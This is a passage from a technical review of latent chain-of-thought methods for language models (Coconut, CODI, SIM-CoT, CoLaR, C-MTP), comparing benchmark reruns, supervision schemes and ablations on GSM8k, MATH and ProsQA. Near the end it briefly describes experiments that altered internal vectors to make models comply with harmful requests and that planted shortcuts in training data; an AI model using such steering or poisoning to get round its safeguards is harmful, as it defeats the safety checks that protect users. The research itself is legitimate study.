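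Adding the decoder to curriculum training improved results by 3.7 points when both versions had one thought per step. It gave no improvement when the model otherwise learned only from answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that, without the curriculum, the model stores each step where the decoder can find it but doesn't use it to work out the answer. CODI has no curriculum either, so its matching loss may be what makes the decoder useful there.

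Wei and colleagues also tried blending each thought with a probability-weighted average of token embeddings, which should make it more like the model's usual inputs. Accuracy on GSM8k rose by 0.1 points for Coconut and 0.2 for SIM-CoT. This is a weaker test because the models had already learned to use unblended thoughts.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tests supervision directly by comparing Coconut runs that start from the same checkpoint, using logic problems. Adding a text target for each replaced reasoning step raises accuracy at every checkpoint from the fourth stage onwards.

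Coconut can also be improved without targets for individual thoughts. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) mixed examples from earlier stages of Coconut's curriculum into the later ones. On GPT-2 this raised accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%, nearly as large an improvement as SIM-CoT's. Some of the problem that seems to come from missing step supervision may therefore come from the model forgetting earlier stages. On Llama 1B the same change helped less, with accuracy of 39.7% compared with 37.0% for ordinary Coconut.

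On GPT-2, weak supervision is the better-supported cause of collapse, and the drift from the token embeddings looks more like a symptom. The cause is less clear in larger models. Chen and colleagues found that thoughts trained only on answers barely helped Llama 1B, which scored 33.8% with them and 33.0% with no-CoT, so weak supervision is a problem there too. But even though SIM-CoT gives each thought a target, it still trails written reasoning by 7 to 10 points at 3B and 8B, and representation shift could account for some of that gap.

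The small number of vectors could also explain this. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* tests a method that supervises a block of positions for each step. On Llama 3B, the method scores 49.7% with one position per step, 67.5% with five and 70.0% with 25. It processes the thoughts differently from SIM-CoT, but its results suggest that one vector may not be enough for a reasoning step.

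It is also unclear how often Llama models collapse, because the distances that define collapse come from GPT-2. Some runs look like collapse, such as Li and colleagues' run of Coconut on the 3B model, which scored only 12.0% where Aichberger and Hochreiter got 41.3%. An unsuitable learning rate could also explain the low score, and measuring the distances between the thoughts would help distinguish the two causes.

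### The need for matching written steps

SIM-CoT roughly doubles the number of parameters during training, because the decoder is as large as the base model. A more serious restriction is that the training solutions must divide into steps that match the continuous thoughts. The equations in GSM8k-Aug divide this way. Prose solutions are less suitable, and SIM-CoT trails CODI in an independent rerun on natural-language traces. The solutions in MATH have no markers between steps, so Li and colleagues left SIM-CoT out of their experiments on that dataset.

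## Longer reasoning traces and unseen problem structures

Yerram and colleagues keep the model at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and vary the reasoning it has to compress, from short equations to solutions of several hundred tokens, whereas the comparisons between GPT-2 and Llama all change the model. On the same Llama 1B, CODI keeps 86% of CoT accuracy with short equations but only 42% on MATH. Hidden states are equally far from the model's training inputs at the start of both experiments, so representation shift alone can't explain the difference.

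### Direct and indirect supervision

Yerram and colleagues group latent reasoning methods by how they use written solutions in training. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT indirectly supervise latents, which are vectors that stand in for written reasoning. Each latent can take any value that helps the model produce the right text afterwards. With direct supervision, the tokens of the written solution determine what each latent should be.

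Direct supervision makes training faster because every latent can be computed from the solution in advance and the whole example processed in one pass, whereas CODI has to produce its thoughts one after another. In timing tests, training steps with direct supervision were 1.2 to 4 times as fast. The number of latents also varies with the length of the solution, while CODI uses a number fixed before training.

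Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, introduced a direct method called CoLaR (compressed latent reasoning). It adds up the embeddings of c consecutive tokens and divides by √c:

    z = (e(x_1) + ... + e(x_c)) / √c

Dividing the sum of the c token embeddings by √c preserves the spread of values found in a normal embedding. Dividing by c would give a plain average, which has a narrower spread because embeddings of different tokens are largely uncorrelated and partly cancel out. A small network then predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next vector, and the program draws the vector at random from that distribution.

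Yerram and colleagues' own method, C-MTP (the last three letters stand for multi-token prediction), predicts tokens instead of vectors. It cuts the solution into spans C_1, C_2 and so on, each s tokens long, and represents each span by its plain average:

    z_i = (1/s) Σ_(t in C_i) e(t)

The model learns to predict all the tokens of the next span:

    L_multi = − Σ_i Σ_(t in C_i) log p(t | question, z_1, ..., z_(i−1))

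A small added network turns the hidden state into s vectors, and the output layer converts each vector into probabilities for one position in the span. Training also includes the usual loss on the answer and CODI's matching loss.

The third equation in the lawn problem is 12 / 4 = 3. With one token for each number or symbol and s = 2, its spans are (12, /), (4, =) and (3, end). If embeddings had only two numbers, with e(12) = (1.0, 0.2) and e(/) = (0.0, 0.6), the first latent would be their average, (0.5, 0.4). If the model receives this latent and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to the 4 and 0.8 to the equals sign, the loss for the second span is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. During training, the next input is the average for (4, =), even if the model would have predicted a 5. At test time, the model averages its own predicted tokens, so a wrong 5 would go into the next latent.

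Averaging discards the order of the tokens, so the spans (1, 2) and (2, 1) produce the same latent. The model also predicts all the tokens of a span at once, each independently of the others. In one error, 3 × 3 = 99, the first position correctly produced a 9 and the second produced another.

C-MTP is a useful comparison for representation shift because its latents are averages of token embeddings. Their distance to the nearest weighted average of embeddings is therefore zero, so they show no mismatch by that lenient measure.

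### Reruns of CODI and SIM-CoT on short equations

Several groups have now trained CODI on Llama 1B with the symbolic form of GSM8k-Aug:

| Reported by | CoT-SFT | CODI | SIM-CoT | Share of CoT kept by CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 61.6 | 55.6 | not tested | 90% |
| Wei and colleagues | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 90% |
| Yerram and colleagues | 61.9 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 86% |
| Li and colleagues | 63.0 | 53.9 | 56.0 | 86% |
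| *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* | 50.0 | 54.6 | not tested | 109% |
| Tan and colleagues | 49.4 | 13.3 | not tested | 27% |

Five of the six CODI scores lie within three points of one another and agree much more closely than the Coconut scores on the same model. The outlier, 13.3%, comes from Tan and colleagues, who wrote their own version because the official code was not yet available. This score is well below what a no-CoT model scores, so it is weak evidence about CODI.

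The 109% comes from *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* sampling answers at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the model pick less probable tokens fairly often. A written solution has about 25 tokens that can go wrong this way, while CODI samples only its answer. With low-temperature or greedy sampling, written reasoning outperforms CODI again.

SIM-CoT also beat CODI in both reruns, but only by 2.1 points in Li and colleagues' and 0.9 in Yerram and colleagues', compared with 3.4 in the original paper. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Yerram and colleagues found SIM-CoT so unstable in training that they left out its results. CODI trained on that model but scored only 44.5%, about 65% of CoT-SFT's 68.2%. Yerram and colleagues are the third group to find that CODI does poorly on a Qwen model.

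C-MTP with two tokens per span scores 53.3% on Llama 1B, level with CODI, though it uses twelve latents on average instead of six. CoLaR scores 41.2% at the same compression.

CoLaR is more interesting for how it changes with model size. Li and colleagues ran it on four base models:

| Base model | CoLaR, GSM8k (%) | Share of CoT kept by CoLaR | Share of CoT kept by CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1 | 26% | 96% |
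| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 29.6 | 49% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.2 | 67% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4 | 81% | 76% |

CODI keeps a smaller share on the larger Llama models than on GPT-2, while CoLaR keeps more with each larger model and overtakes CODI on Llama 3B. SIM-CoT still beats CoLaR there, with 61.4%. Strong base models inflate this share, but CoLaR's gain over answering directly also rises. Against Wei and colleagues' no-CoT scores, CoLaR is 8 points worse on GPT-2, 13 points better on Llama 1B and 19 points better on Llama 3B. CoLaR helps only on the larger models, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

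One would expect this if heavily pretrained models work better with latents built from token embeddings. Tuning could also explain it, because Tan and colleagues developed CoLaR on Llama, not GPT-2, and Li and colleagues mostly kept each method's original settings.

### Longer solutions to similar problems

The symbolic solutions are unusually short. In one GSM8k-Aug problem, Bella buys 18 packs of 12 chocolates, gives away 6 packs and wants to know how many dozens are left. The symbolic solution is 18 × 12 = 216, 216 − 6 × 12 = 144 and 144 / 12 = 12. The natural-language solution puts each equation into a sentence. A language model's own solution is a numbered list that restates the facts before each calculation and ends by repeating the answer.

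Yerram and colleagues trained Llama 1B on all three forms and on MATH. For the model-written solutions and MATH, the base model attempted every training problem, and they kept only the solutions with correct answers:

| Training solutions | Training problems | Average tokens | CoT-SFT | CODI | C-MTP | CODI's share | C-MTP's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM, symbolic | 380,015 | 21 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 86% | 86% |
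| GSM, natural language | 380,013 | 56 | 53.7 | 47.8 | 43.5 | 89% | 81% |
| GSM, model-written | 206,701 | 134 | 44.0 | 28.4 | 35.2 | 65% | 80% |
| MATH, model-written | 3,587 | 243 | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 42% | 31% |

The first three rows show accuracy on the GSM8k test set, and the last row shows accuracy on MATH. C-MTP uses two tokens per span in every row. CODI uses six thoughts in the first two rows and ten in the last two. At test time, CoT-SFT generates longer solutions than those it was trained on, averaging 350 tokens on MATH.

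Extra words alone don't reduce the share of CoT accuracy that CODI keeps. That share is slightly higher with sentences than with bare equations, and Shen and colleagues found the same on Llama 1B, where CODI scored 49.7% and CoT scored 54.1%. CODI uses a fixed number of latent thoughts, which forces it to leave out filler. C-MTP has to predict the filler along with the equations, so it loses more accuracy. With natural-language solutions, CoLaR falls to 23.5% and SIM-CoT scores 44.4%, both below CODI.

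CODI loses its advantage over no-CoT models when it is trained on model-written solutions. Yerram and colleagues, who report a GSM8k test score of 28.4% for CODI in this setting, don't include a no-CoT baseline. However, Shen and colleagues' no-CoT model scored 30.9% on the same test, and it also beat CODI on SVAMP, GSM-Hard and MultiArith. These results come from two different papers, but they suggest that CODI learned almost nothing useful from the longer solutions. CODI's 65% share of CoT accuracy is misleading because a model that answers directly already reaches about half of CoT accuracy.

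The calculations needed for these problems are much the same in all three forms, so it is hard to argue that the thoughts ran out of room for them. Increasing the number of thoughts from ten to twenty lowered the score slightly, to 27.5%. Two other causes seem plausible:

- **Less training.** CODI had 5 epochs on 206,701 problems here, compared with 8 epochs on 380,015 symbolic ones. That is about a third as many training examples in total.
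- **A shortcut for the teacher.** CODI leaves out the last equation to prevent copying, but model-written solutions tend to state the answer again at the end. The shortcut would return unless training removed every mention of it.

### Supplying the correct solution

C-MTP could lose accuracy because an average of several embeddings is hard to read, or because the model predicts the wrong tokens. Yerram and colleagues separated these causes by giving the trained model the first part of the correct solution, already compressed into latents, and letting it generate the rest. On natural-language solutions to GSM8k test problems, they found:

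| Correct solution supplied | CoT-SFT | C-MTP, 2 tokens per span | C-MTP, 4 tokens per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.1 | 44.6 | 26.1 |
| first 30% | 59.7 | 42.1 | 21.2 |
| first 50% | 65.9 | 49.1 | 26.5 |
| first 80% | 84.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| all | 99.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

When the model receives the whole solution, averaging lowers the score by 4.7 points with two tokens per span and by 11.3 points with four. Yerram and colleagues conclude that most of C-MTP's drop in score comes from wrong predictions and the further errors they cause. On symbolic solutions, averaging barely lowers the score, which is 97% to 100% when the model receives the whole solution.

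The bottom row is an easy test, however, because a complete solution usually contains the final answer. The model only has to find that number in the averaged vectors and copy it, so it could do well and still have trouble calculating with them.

The middle rows suggest that early errors in the solution are not the main problem for C-MTP. Starting from a correct first half raises CoT-SFT's score by 13 points, but raises C-MTP's by less than half a point with four tokens per span. C-MTP evidently makes enough new mistakes in the second half to cancel the benefit. The supplied text may also be worded differently from what the model would write, which could explain why supplying 30% of the solution lowers C-MTP's scores.

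Once a mistake occurs, it does carry forward. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. C-MTP correctly produces 16 − 3 = 13 but then multiplies by 4 instead of subtracting. It continues with 13 × 4 = 52, 52 − 16 = 36 and 36 × 2 = 72, and answers $72 instead of $18. The arithmetic in each equation is correct.

Longer text is less of a problem when a slightly wrong word does little harm. Yerram and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on CommonsenseQA, with written reasoning that averages 79 tokens at test time. C-MTP scored 70.7% with two tokens per span and 71.0% with five, although its text became garbled. CODI scored 77.1%, compared with 74.4% for CoT-SFT.

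### MATH

Yerram and colleagues describe the loss on MATH as a drop of roughly 60%, which is relative to the CoT-SFT score. On Llama 1B, accuracy falls from 23.8% to 9.9%, a relative drop of 58% (13.9 points). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it falls from about 53% to 14.5%, a relative drop of 73%.

Other groups also found large losses, though not always as large:

| Reported by | Base model | CoT-SFT | Best latent method | Share of CoT kept |
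|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yerram and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 23.8 | 9.9 (CODI) | 42% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 53 | 14.5 (CODI) | 27% |
| *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* | Llama 3.2 1B | 16.2 | 7.7 (CODI) | 48% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 21.0 | 11.0 (their own) | 52% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 38.6 | 19.6 (their own) | 51% |
| Tan and colleagues, main set-up | Llama 3.2 1B | 9.7 | 5.3 (CoLaR) | 54% |
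| Tan and colleagues, second set-up | Llama, 1B | 28.6 | 19.8 (CoLaR) | 69% |
| | Llama, 8B | 54.6 | 45.8 (CoLaR) | 84% |

The table leaves out results with reinforcement learning. Some of the higher shares come from weak baselines. Llama 1B scored 24.0% before any fine-tuning in Yerram and colleagues' test, but Tan and colleagues' CoT-SFT version scored only 9.7%. Li and colleagues' 3B model scored 21.0%. Tan's and Li's groups probably both trained on the terse solutions that come with MATH, which seems to have made the models worse at written reasoning. CoLaR's 5.3% is 54% of Tan and colleagues' baseline but would be only 22% of Yerram and colleagues' 23.8%.

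Tan and colleagues' second set-up, which follows the protocol of an earlier compression method called TokenSkip, is harder to dismiss because its baselines are strong. With an 8-billion-parameter model, CoLaR keeps 84% of CoT accuracy there while using about 68 latents instead of 168 written reasoning tokens. Either larger models handle long solutions better or something in that protocol makes the task easier. Nobody has run CODI or C-MTP under the same conditions.

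Yerram and colleagues' MATH result is hard to interpret because the training set was so small. It contained only the 3,587 MATH training problems that Llama 1B solved, so MATH differs from the GSM settings in amount of data as well as in difficulty and solution length. CODI needs a lot of data even on easy problems. When they trained it on 50,000 symbolic GSM8k-Aug problems, it scored 20.9% on GSM8k, compared with 53.0% when trained on the full set. With 3,587 examples, it might have failed on problems of any length.

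Qwen solved 5,976 training problems and still showed a large gap. Yerram and colleagues take this as a hint that more data might not close the gap, but 5,976 problems is still a tiny number. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* provides better evidence because it trained on long solutions from OpenR1-Math-220k, a much larger collection. CODI kept 48% of CoT accuracy there, so too little data probably explains only part of the loss.

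A fixed number of thoughts should cause the most trouble when a problem has many steps and each one matters. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI on long chains of modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by a set number, the modulus, counts. CODI struggled when it couldn't skip any part of the chain, but it made up much of its shortfall when the modulus was composite. A composite modulus can make early steps irrelevant. For example, multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives 0 modulo 6, whatever number came before.

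Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a related pattern on GSM8k. Among the problems that CODI on GPT-2 answered correctly, they could read a full reference solution from its latent thoughts for 85% of two-step problems but only 20% of five-step problems. The figures for Coconut were 99% and 38%. The models may store longer solutions in a form that is harder to read, or they may reach those answers without working through every step.

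C-MTP used an average of 164 latents on MATH instead of ten, and it built them by averaging familiar embeddings. It still scored 7.4%, compared with CODI's 9.9%. A small number of vectors therefore cannot be the only obstacle on long solutions, and neither can unfamiliar inputs, unless averages of embeddings are themselves too unfamiliar.

Yerram and colleagues limit their conclusions to supervised fine-tuning of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. They suggest that future methods might combine the two kinds of supervision or switch between latents and ordinary text.

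### A training set built from few templates

GSM8k-Aug is about fifty times as large as the original GSM8k training set, but much less varied than its size suggests. Yerram and colleagues replaced the numbers in each symbolic solution with letters to obtain its structure. The lawn problem becomes:

    a − b = r0,   r0 / c = r1,   d / r1 = r2,   e × r2 = r3

The most common structure, a single division, accounts for 24,353 training problems. The ten most common cover 28% of the training set, the top 100 cover 53%, and about 3,000 cover 80%.

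A model could therefore do well by learning to recognise common templates and fill in the numbers. To test this, Yerram and colleagues took the problems with two, three and four steps and divided each group into two halves that shared no structures. They trained Llama 1B on one half and tested it on unused problems from both. C-MTP used four tokens per span, and CODI had four, six or eight thoughts, depending on the number of steps. Averaged over both directions, the results were:

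| Steps | Method | Structures seen in training (%) | Unseen structures (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C-MTP | 72.9 | 57.0 | 15.9 |
| 2 | CODI | 75.8 | 57.7 | 18.1 |
| 3 | C-MTP | 55.9 | 44.5 | 11.4 |
| 3 | CODI | 41.1 | 26.8 | 14.4 |
| 4 | C-MTP | 33.0 | 24.4 | 8.6 |
| 4 | CODI | 18.2 | 15.5 | 2.7 |

Yerram and colleagues emphasise the scores on unseen structures. In one direction, CODI scored 27.1% with three steps and 13.8% with four, while C-MTP scored 42.9% and 24.0%. They suggest that indirect supervision makes a model overfit to the structures it was trained on.

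The scores on seen structures are evidence against that explanation. CODI was already about 15 points behind C-MTP on those structures with both three and four steps. From seen to unseen structures, CODI's score drops only slightly more than C-MTP's with two or three steps, and less with four. CODI's low scores mostly reflect how badly it learned these problems in the first place.

Lack of data could again be the reason. The reported percentages fit test sets of 1,022 three-step and 470 four-step problems. These were 2% of each half, so the halves had only about 51,000 and 23,500 problems. CODI also did badly with 50,000 examples drawn from the whole dataset, and C-MTP generally does better than CODI with fewer than 100,000 examples. The test is therefore better evidence of how much data CODI needs than of how well it generalises.

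Both methods lose accuracy on unseen structures, which matters for earlier claims of robustness. Shen and colleagues based their claim on small leads over CoT-SFT with GPT-2. Wei and colleagues credit SIM-CoT's step supervision for its results on SVAMP, GSM-Hard and MultiArith. Li and colleagues say that results on these datasets show "genuine arithmetic reasoning rather than shallow pattern matching". But GSM-Hard has the same structures as GSM8k, and SVAMP and MultiArith problems are short enough that their structures are probably common in GSM8k-Aug. A model that had learned only the common structures could therefore do well on all three datasets.

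So these test sets don't measure whether a model can combine operations in ways that don't appear in its training data. The held-out test comes closer to measuring this, but it has no CoT-SFT results. Written reasoning might lose just as much accuracy on unseen structures, in which case the weakness would come from the training data rather than from latent reasoning.

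## Whether the gains on small models came from the continuous thoughts

Coconut's training gives GPT-2 six vectors to compute with and removes the written reasoning gradually instead of leaving it out from the start. The no-CoT baseline has neither the vectors nor this gradual curriculum, so a gain over that baseline could come from either one. If the curriculum produced the gain on GPT-2, a smaller gain on Llama is weak evidence of how well continuous thoughts transfer.

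### Coconut with the thoughts taken out

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 variants to separate the two changes. One keeps the curriculum but replaces the continuous thoughts with pause tokens, which are special tokens with a learned embedding that doesn't depend on the problem. The model gets extra positions to compute in, but it can't feed its last hidden state back in as the next input. Another keeps the curriculum and puts nothing in place of the deleted steps. iCoT does the same on a finer schedule.

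| GPT-2, accuracy (%) | Curriculum | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thoughts (Coconut) | yes | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens | yes | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Nothing in their place | yes | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| iCoT | yes, token by token | 30.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 |
| Continuous thoughts | no | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Pause tokens | no | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| No-CoT | no | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

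On ProsQA, every model trained with a curriculum scores between 95 and 99%, while every model trained without one scores about 76%. Continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by 0.4 points, or two of the 500 test problems, and iCoT beats both without any continuous thoughts. The lead of almost 20 points that continuous thoughts have over written reasoning therefore comes from the curriculum. ProntoQA shows the same pattern. Hao and colleagues concede that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on these two datasets.

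On GSM8k, by contrast, the curriculum alone adds 5.1 points to the no-CoT score, pause tokens add another 2.5, and continuous thoughts add another 10.0, a little over half of Coconut's 17.6-point gain. The contribution of the thoughts looks smaller next to iCoT, which reaches 30.0% with a more careful schedule and no extra positions. But Cui and colleagues found that a better schedule, which mixes earlier stages into later ones, also helps Coconut, so the comparison with iCoT isn't quite fair.

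### The search hypothesis

Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to show a specific advantage of continuous thoughts. A small problem of the same kind might say that Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug, and every wug is a blicket, then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model that writes its steps has to choose between wug and zug before it knows which one leads to the answer. When GPT-2 chooses badly, it often invents a link or ends at the wrong name. A continuous thought is a vector, which could represent both names at once. This could let the model do something like a breadth-first search, which examines everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on.

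There is theoretical support for this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a construction by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues in which the i-th thought is the average embedding of all the names reachable in i links:

    z_i = (1/|V_i|) Σ_(v in V_i) e(v)

For Rex, V_1 contains dax, V_2 contains wug and zug, and V_3 contains blicket. Each pass through the model moves the whole set one link further, and the final thought is closer to blicket than to gorple. A two-layer transformer is enough to do this. Holding several candidates in one vector is called superposition. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) presents it as the main theoretical reason to expect parallel reasoning from continuous thoughts. The construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that fine-tuning GPT-2 finds them.

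Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's latent thoughts as a search that keeps several routes open at first and then narrows them down. Their empirical evidence came from stopping the latent mode after one or two thoughts, making the model continue in text, and recording the probability of each name it might write first. In one problem, "lempus" was the most likely name after one thought, with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus" was the most likely, with a probability of 0.87, although it follows from a different first step. Across the test set, the probability was spread over more names after the first thought than after the second.

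*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* repeats the measurement with the pause-token variant as a control. On both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, pause tokens reproduce the pattern, with rising probability on the right names and less spread at later steps. The pattern therefore does not come from feeding hidden states back. The curriculum is a more likely source, because at stage k it trains the model to write step k+1 after k replaced steps, which should make names at that depth probable whatever fills the k positions.

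### Removing the thoughts on logic problems

A more direct test is to take a trained Coconut model and remove its thoughts. In Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, the test covers GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a newer family of small open models with far more pretraining. They gave each model the ProsQA question with no thoughts and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

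| ProsQA accuracy (%) | CoT-SFT | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest loss is one point. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded GPT-2's continuous thoughts, the final answer was the most probable name from start to finish. In the model trained on written steps, the next name on the route was the most probable until the last step, as expected from step-by-step reasoning.

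Dilgren and Wiegreffe got the same result on GPT-2 and Llama 1B by ending the latent mode early. On ProsQA, Coconut reached its final answer before the first thought on almost every problem, whereas CoT-SFT needed 98% of its written steps on GPT-2 and 75% on Llama. They also replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, which removes anything specific to the problem. This changed accuracy on the two logic datasets by at most 0.2 points for both Coconut and CODI. They argue that the leading name in the search measurements was usually the final answer, so the apparent narrowing was growing confidence in an answer the model already had.

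To test where the gains came from, a single model can be trained to answer directly, with written steps or with continuous thoughts, depending on a control token. GPT-2 answers 76.0% of ProsQA problems correctly when it trains only on direct answers. Training it on Coconut's curriculum as well raises its direct-answer accuracy to 94.2%, the same as in its latent mode. On Llama 1B, direct-answer accuracy rises from 87.8% to 99.8%, again matching the latent mode. Combining direct answers with CODI, which has no curriculum, raises GPT-2's accuracy only to 79.8%.

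On ProntoQA and ProsQA, continuous thoughts gave GPT-2 no measurable advantage, and Llama 1B doesn't use them. Coconut's high ProsQA score on Llama shows that the curriculum's benefit carries over from GPT-2, but it isn't evidence that a heavily pretrained model can reason in hidden states.

The continuous thoughts can affect the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* identifies the directions in each thought to which the loss is most sensitive. Strongly amplifying these directions changes some ProsQA answers, but removing them from the unamplified thoughts has almost no effect.

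A latent method can also depend on its vectors without gaining from them. Cui and colleagues found that CoLaR, which ties each latent to particular tokens, falls to roughly chance on ProsQA when it is given no latents. But even with all its latents, CoLaR on GPT-2 scores 77.5%, about the same as no-CoT.

### Models that do seem to search

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Without the continuous thoughts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% with two layers and from 91.2% to 34.1% with twelve. The thoughts gave most probability to the correct next name and some to its neighbours, roughly as the search hypothesis predicts.

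The contrast with fine-tuned GPT-2 suggests that pretraining discourages search, but the models also differ in other ways. The models trained from scratch learned to output the i-th node on the route after i thoughts. Without any thoughts, they may be outputting an early node, which would explain why they score far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They also never trained on whole written solutions in this set-up. Another version learned written reasoning first and still showed signs of superposition, so learning to predict text doesn't always remove it.

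Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined pretraining more closely using Pythia-1B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout the process. They fed each snapshot equal blends of several random token embeddings and measured the entropy of its output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy started near its maximum and fell steadily during pretraining. They conclude that the last layers learn to commit to one token during pretraining.

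This comparison varies pretraining while holding model size fixed, but it is weak evidence about latent reasoning. An untrained model is unsure about every input, and any successful training makes it more confident, so lower entropy on blended inputs doesn't show that the model has lost the information in the blend or would be worse at learning to use continuous thoughts.

### Swapped thoughts and planted shortcuts in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

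*Do Latent Tokens Think?* extends these tests to Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B, all trained with Coconut on ProntoQA. In one experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using reasoning taken from a different question. Swapping written reasoning lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping continuous thoughts left it at 61%. Across the four models, the swap changed 53 to 75% of answers with written reasoning and 8 to 23% with continuous thoughts.

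These models had learned to use continuous thoughts on made-up categories, not on MMLU, so there was little reason for the thoughts to contain anything useful about the questions. A written trace also tends to state an answer, so swapping in a different trace can mislead the model. A second experiment, which altered the models' internal vectors to make them comply with harmful requests, has the same problem. On the two Llama models, altering written reasoning worked in at least half of cases, while altering thoughts worked in at most 5%. This experiment measures how easily someone can steer the model's behaviour, which has little to do with multi-step reasoning.

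Another pair of experiments planted shortcuts in the training data of Llama 3 8B:

- **A favoured option.** About 75% of the correct answers in the MMLU training set were option C. On a balanced test, around 70% of the Coconut model's wrong answers were then C, compared with about 30% after ordinary training.
- **A revealing passage.** HotpotQA asks questions that require combining several facts. Each training question came with a passage full of details related to the answer. The Coconut model then scored close to 100% when a test passage pointed to the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored a little over 60% in all three cases.

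The model fails severely when the test data shifts, but it isn't clear that latent reasoning is responsible. Most models would learn to rely on a shortcut that predicts the answer so well, and the experiments don't include an equivalent model trained on written steps. The paper points out that errors caused by the passages jumped from 20% to nearly 100% after the first epoch, when latent tokens entered training. But the second epoch also doubled the model's exposure to the shortcut.

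### Arithmetic: different reliance on GPT-2 and Llama

On GSM8k, all the tests find that GPT-2 uses its thoughts. Three groups disturbed them in different ways, and each also tested Llama 1B:

| GSM8k accuracy before → after (%) | Coconut, GPT-2 | Coconut, Llama 1B | CODI, GPT-2 | CODI, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts replaced by their average (Dilgren and Wiegreffe) | 33.1 → 7.1 | 35.7 → 29.9 | 42.2 → 10.7 | 56.0 → 31.0 |
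| Large random noise added (Cui and colleagues) | 34.1 → 3.8 | 37.0 → 20.6 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 55.6 → 27.5 |
| Thoughts removed (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*) | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |

Coconut loses 26 to 30 points on GPT-2 in every row. On Llama the loss ranges from 5.8 to 21.1 points, so the three tests give different estimates of how much that model relies on its continuous thoughts.

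The first row is the easiest to interpret because averaging removes only the information about the particular problem, leaving the six positions in place with inputs of the usual kind. With averaged thoughts, Coconut scores 29.9% and CODI 31.0%, about the same as the 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe's no-CoT Llama scored by answering directly. Coconut loses little because it had gained little, but CODI loses its whole 25-point gain, which shows that a larger model's answers can still depend on its continuous thoughts.

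The other two tests also disrupt the format that the model learned. The noise was about a hundred times as large as the vectors. When Cui and colleagues added the same noise to the last token of written reasoning, accuracy on ProsQA fell below 1%, far worse than guessing, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Removing positions is also disruptive. On Llama, the pause-token variant falls from 26.8% to 3.9% without its pause tokens, although their embeddings contain nothing about the problem, because the model never learned to answer without those positions in the final training stage. Coconut's drop to 12.1% is probably partly due to the same disruption.

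GPT-2 falls well below its no-CoT score of 16.8% even with averaged thoughts. It seems to have lost the ability to answer directly, so it depends on the thoughts more than it gains from them.

Other measurements support the difference between the methods on Llama. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* uses activation patching, which copies internal vectors from a run on one problem into a run on another and checks how far this restores the first answer. The restored share is

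    effect = 1 − KL(original, patched) / KL(original, other problem)

where KL measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ. Copying all the thoughts restores much of the answer for Coconut on GPT-2 and for CODI on both models. For Coconut on Llama it restores almost nothing.

With Llama, Coconut's continuous thoughts also barely change from one step to the next. About 85% of their variation is between problems, compared with 26% on GPT-2, so the six thoughts for any one problem are similar. This resembles latent collapse, except that the thoughts still differ from problem to problem.

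Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded intermediate results from the thoughts, then changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed correctly. For Coconut, the share of correct answers with a complete verified solution was up to 49 percentage points lower on Llama than on GPT-2. For CODI, the shares differed by at most 8 points.

There is also direct evidence that thoughts can hold the steps of a calculation. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, a three-layer model trained with CODI computes

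    s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1   (modulo 50)

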